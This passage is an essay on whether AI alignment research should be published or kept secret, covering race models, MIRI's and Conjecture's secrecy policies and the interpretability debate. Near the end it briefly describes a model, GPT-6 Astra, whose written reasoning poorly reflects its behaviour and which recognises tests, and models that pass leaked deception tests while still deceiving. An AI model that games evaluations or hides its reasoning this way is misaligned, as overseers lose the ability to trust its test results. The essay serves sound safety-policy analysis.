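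If a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. The first formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, *ε*. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by *ε* / *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning without the cut, in which case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain *εse* / *μ* equals the loss *ε* / *n* when *s* is *μ* / (*en*).

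The formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Range of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that might already be ahead has a lot to lose by cutting safety. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones cut safety to catch up. But a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, so private information does limited harm when capabilities vary widely. With public information, the winner cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both teams are. This is why public information is worse in the second row, though it is better in the third, where the teams are less hostile.

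Publication can give rivals an alignment technique as well as information about the team that developed it. Suppose a published technique halves the performance that a team has to give up for any level of safety. This is mathematically the same as doubling *μ*, so it moves the race from the first row to the second. The risk then falls from 67% to 33% if capabilities stay private, or to 42% if publication also reveals every team's capability. In this example, the technique reduces the danger by more than the lost secrecy adds to it. The model can't show how much sooner the winner would finish, because the score determines only who comes first.

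### How much a small lead matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. Two states race for a dangerous technology, and the chance that one of them wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 65% chance if *m* is 6, and near certainty if *m* is very large.

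In one example where the states are very hostile, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting safety, and a state that knows it is far behind may stop competing. If a tiny lead decides the race, two states that know they are close will both cut safety to win. States that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

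Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented this race. But public information encouraged a race when the launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a small lead in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme didn't provoke its rivals into a race.

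These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them and couldn't measure *m* in any. The researchers advise that disclosure helps most early on, when progress is uncertain, and can be dangerous near the finish. American, German and Soviet physicists published important findings on nuclear fission until about 1940, and American scientists began to conceal theirs once a bomb seemed achievable.

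If the leading AI companies are only months apart and expect a small lead to be decisive, they should worry about publishing evidence of how capable their models are. An alignment result usually reveals less about this than a new method for training stronger agents does. A company can also describe a failure it found in an old model without revealing how capable its newest one is.

Openness can also help companies agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust such agreements need. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modeled a pact under which the winner gives away a large share of its profits. Rivals then lose less by coming second, so they invest more in safety. When companies know each other's capabilities, the race becomes more dangerous, but there is often a wider range of pacts that all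 of them would gain by joining, which can make the race easier to end.

A company or country could also trade its results for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The leader can't trade results it has already published. But withholding a result for this purpose makes sense only if a deal is a realistic prospect, because other developers go without the result in the meantime.

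### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

In 2018 MIRI, then mainly a research group working on alignment theory, decided to keep most of its new results private. Under the "nondisclosed-by-default" policy described in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, staff would release a result only if someone explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

MIRI was trying to resolve basic confusions about concepts such as optimisation, and it couldn't predict what else its answers might be good for. It said they might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks how large the rounding errors in a calculation could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar advance in alignment would be safe to publish. The answers might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but which researchers relied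 on to invent systems that can. An advance of that kind might speed up AI in ways that nobody would notice for five or ten years.

MIRI also believed that secrecy would help its staff think. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, because they would have to work out the consequences before telling anyone. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI thought that publishing half-formed ideas would take a lot of time and help few people. It compared its notes to the laboratory journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations.

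MIRI expected nondisclosure to make it substantially harder to recruit researchers, raise money, get outside criticism and collaborate with people working on the same problems. But it expected faster research to more than make up for these difficulties, and it still described its research as nondisclosed by default in *2018 in review* (2019).

MIRI's leaders later came to think that their past alignment research had failed, and by 2024 the organisation was turning to policy and public outreach. In the discussion under *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, one reader welcomed this change, agreed that alignment research was unlikely to keep up with AI, and concluded that people had to slow AI down instead.

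MIRI was working on a very hard problem and might have failed just as completely in public. But outsiders couldn't correct mistakes in work they never saw, or continue it after MIRI lost hope. They also can't tell whether secrecy kept a dangerous idea from spreading. MIRI noted that its worry about publishing mattered less if powerful AI was close, because theoretical insights would have no time to influence how companies build it. By that reasoning, the case for keeping this kind of theory secret is much weaker in 2026 than it was in 2018.

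### Conjecture's three levels of disclosure

Conjecture, the company that later criticised Christiano's defence of RLHF, trained and studied large models, so its researchers were more likely to come across something that companies could use at once. In *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), it set out rules for "infohazards", by which it meant information that could bring powerful AI sooner. Every project had one of three levels:

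- Only named individuals could know about a secret project.
- Staff could discuss a private project with certain groups, such as another safety organisation.
- Anyone could know about a public project.

A project that might conceivably advance capabilities started as secret. Publishing a private result required the agreement of everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior managers, would lose their job.

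Conjecture gave five examples of information to protect. Three were obvious, such as code that trains networks faster. The other two concerned published techniques, and the secret was that Conjecture was using them or interested in using them. Attention from a respected laboratory may be enough to make others try an obscure technique. Likewise, a company that announces it has adopted a known alignment method tells its competitors that the method is worth the trouble, which is useful if the method mainly adds safety.

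Conjecture limited the number of people who knew each secret because trust "does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a set of secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% each it is 4%. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping the secrets for one year, the chance that all 30 keep them for five years is 22%. In the first of the three publication cases, secrecy would have had to last more than two years to have any effect.

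The policy specifies who decides, but beyond its examples it gives little guidance on judging whether an idea is dangerous. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the policy worked, because they wouldn't see the ideas it kept secret. Conjecture published the policy partly so that other organisations could adopt similar rules and talk to it more freely.

### The argument over interpretability

The most detailed public debate about withholding alignment work concerned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers who understood a model's internal workings might catch it planning to deceive them, but they might also learn how to build a more capable model.

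The debate started partly because of H3, a new design for language models. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had studied "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. People concerned about AI safety feared that this work had contributed to H3, a more capable design. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered the problem in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* in 2023.

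They identified three ways that interpretability research could make models more capable. A researcher might discover an improvement, give someone else the idea for one, or build a tool that makes it quicker to test changes to a model. They knew of no case in which making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable, but they knew of two capability papers whose authors confirmed that the work on induction heads was a core motivation.

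This wasn't very reassuring, since interpretability might have been harmless only because it didn't yet work well. Hobbhahn and Chan expected its value for safety and for capabilities to grow together. They also thought a few findings would have most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless too.

They recommended that researchers first share a finding with a few trusted people if it seems fundamental, and publish it widely if it mainly helps to detect a problem or confirms an earlier discovery. A researcher can widen the audience later but can't make a published result secret again. They also told beginners not to worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to be dangerous.

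Several researchers gave very different answers when asked about publishing alignment results. Lucius Bushnaq thought alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that was roughly as good as GPT-2. He expected that much understanding to bring large gains in capability, and wanted organisations to get used to confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Neel Nanda thought researchers should consider whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities, but he thought indirect effects were too hard to trace and that trying to do so would paralyse the field. He cared more about what people chose to study. Stephen Casper agreed that the choice of project matters, and suggested that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing. He also pointed out that many methods for making a network easier to interpret make it perform worse.

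Nate Soares, who led MIRI when it adopted its policy, still supported interpretability research. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* he urged researchers to keep their work closed once it could significantly advance the most capable systems. He proposed a network of people from different organisations who share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance those systems.

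One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post favoured publication because very few people work on interpretability and very many work on capabilities, so a published result should help the first group proportionally much more. Another replied that safety and capability depend on the same understanding, just as quantum mechanics led to both the nuclear reactor and the bomb. If so, the small number of interpretability researchers isn't a reason to publish, because everyone who works on capabilities can use the result too.

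The reactor comparison is strongest for fundamental insights. It seems weaker for a tool that only detects whether a model is lying, because a developer that wants a more capable model still has to work out how to build one.

A reader in the discussion also quoted a good argument against secrecy by the writer 1a3orn. It compares interpretability to cars and software, which became good because thousands of people used them and made small improvements. If interpretability needs one brilliant idea, a closed group might find it. If it needs a reliable tool that everyone who trains a model can use, secrecy could prevent it from ever becoming good. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead five years from now in exchange for tools that let everybody look inside their models. That is a large speedup, far more than the 8–16 weeks Habryka estimated for the whole release of ChatGPT.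 The value of the trade depends on whether developers would use the tools to find dangerous faults or mostly to improve performance.

Chan later revisited H3 in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, writing that he knew of no advance researchers had credited to interpretability that had made it into the most capable models. He added that this didn't justify publishing everything, because so few advances of any kind last that the record is weak evidence, and one that did last could have a very large effect.

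*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by contrast, credits the study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to each other, with "numerous fundamental improvements". The two accounts are partly compatible, because the second includes informal analysis by people trying to improve their models. Those people would probably have done that analysis whatever safety researchers published.

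Interpretability researchers didn't generally adopt Soares's proposal. In 2025, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field's unsolved problems. Their co-authors included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, as well as Nanda, Casper and Bushnaq. Bushnaq had argued for stronger secrecy two years earlier, but evidently thought a list of open problems was safe to share.

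### Publishing what models can do

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023), Christiano argued that people should also be open about what existing models can and can't do, especially when the models act as agents, even though this might attract more investment. If people know what models can do, they are less likely to be surprised by a sudden jump in capabilities, and governments and companies can prepare. He also thought agents built from language models were a relatively safe kind of AI, because they work in steps that people can read.

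This repeats his overhang argument, but for knowledge instead of products. It is more convincing for information than for RLHF, since a table of test results doesn't itself make a model more useful. But the point about readable steps is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, because its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

AI companies have since published a good deal about their models' faults. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own misalignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Anthropic's models or better on most of Anthropic's tests. Each company received criticism from a competitor without revealing its training methods.

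Such an exercise can expose faults that a company's own tests miss, and it reveals little that would help a rival build a stronger system. But these models were already on sale, so the results couldn't delay their release. Testing unreleased models could delay a release, but each company would then learn how advanced the other's models were. An outside evaluator such as METR could avoid this by running the tests and publishing only the faults.

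Anthropic has said it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs each result's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI progress, and formally reviews difficult cases. In 2026 it published the methods its automated researchers found and the mistakes its auditors made. OpenAI described how it fixed its long-running model but not how long the fix had delayed the model's use. Outsiders can therefore learn how companies fix faults more easily than how the fixes affect deployment dates.

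Publishing a test can make it less useful. Hobbhahn and Chan call this "leaking the alignment test set". If developers train a model on a published test for deception, the model may pass while still deceiving people in ways that the test doesn't cover. Later models may also read about the test online. This is a near-term concern because Astra was already very good at recognising tests.

Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing the method but withholding some of the test scenarios. Suppose they publish 800 scenarios and hold back 200. If a model behaves well in 99% of the published scenarios but only 90% of the others, it has probably learned the published scenarios rather than the behaviour they test. A developer that tested only on the published scenarios would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten and might deploy the model too soon.

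### Sharing with only a few developers

Soares and Conjecture both proposed versions of a compromise, selective sharing. But a network of trusted people will mostly include careful developers. If the result is a technique that makes systems safer, they are the developers most likely to respond by deploying sooner at the same risk. The network leaves out the careless developer that deploys immediately, which has the most safety to gain from the technique.

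But the network is right to keep a careless developer from getting a result that mainly makes systems more capable, because the developer would use it to build something stronger. A result that improves both safety and capability is harder to deal with. If the safety part works on its own, the inventors can publish that part and keep the rest private. Otherwise, they have to guess how the careless developer would use the whole result.

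A careless developer may not use an alignment technique even when one is available. If the technique is expensive or makes the model perform worse, the developer will be slow to adopt it without pressure from customers or the law. Open publication helps because other people can't turn the technique into cheap software, and regulators can't require it, while only a few companies know about it.

Secrecy also means fewer people check whether the result is right. If a company overestimates how much its private technique reduces risk, it may deploy too soon, and no outside researcher can find the mistake by trying the technique on another model. Hobbhahn and Chan add that people who expect to publish work harder to make sure their findings are sound.

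The network also has to keep its results secret. If it has 100 members and each has a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that nothing leaks is only 37%. A leak can be worse than publication, because the first outsiders to get the result may be the ones who most want to use it, while independent researchers and regulators still don't know it exists.
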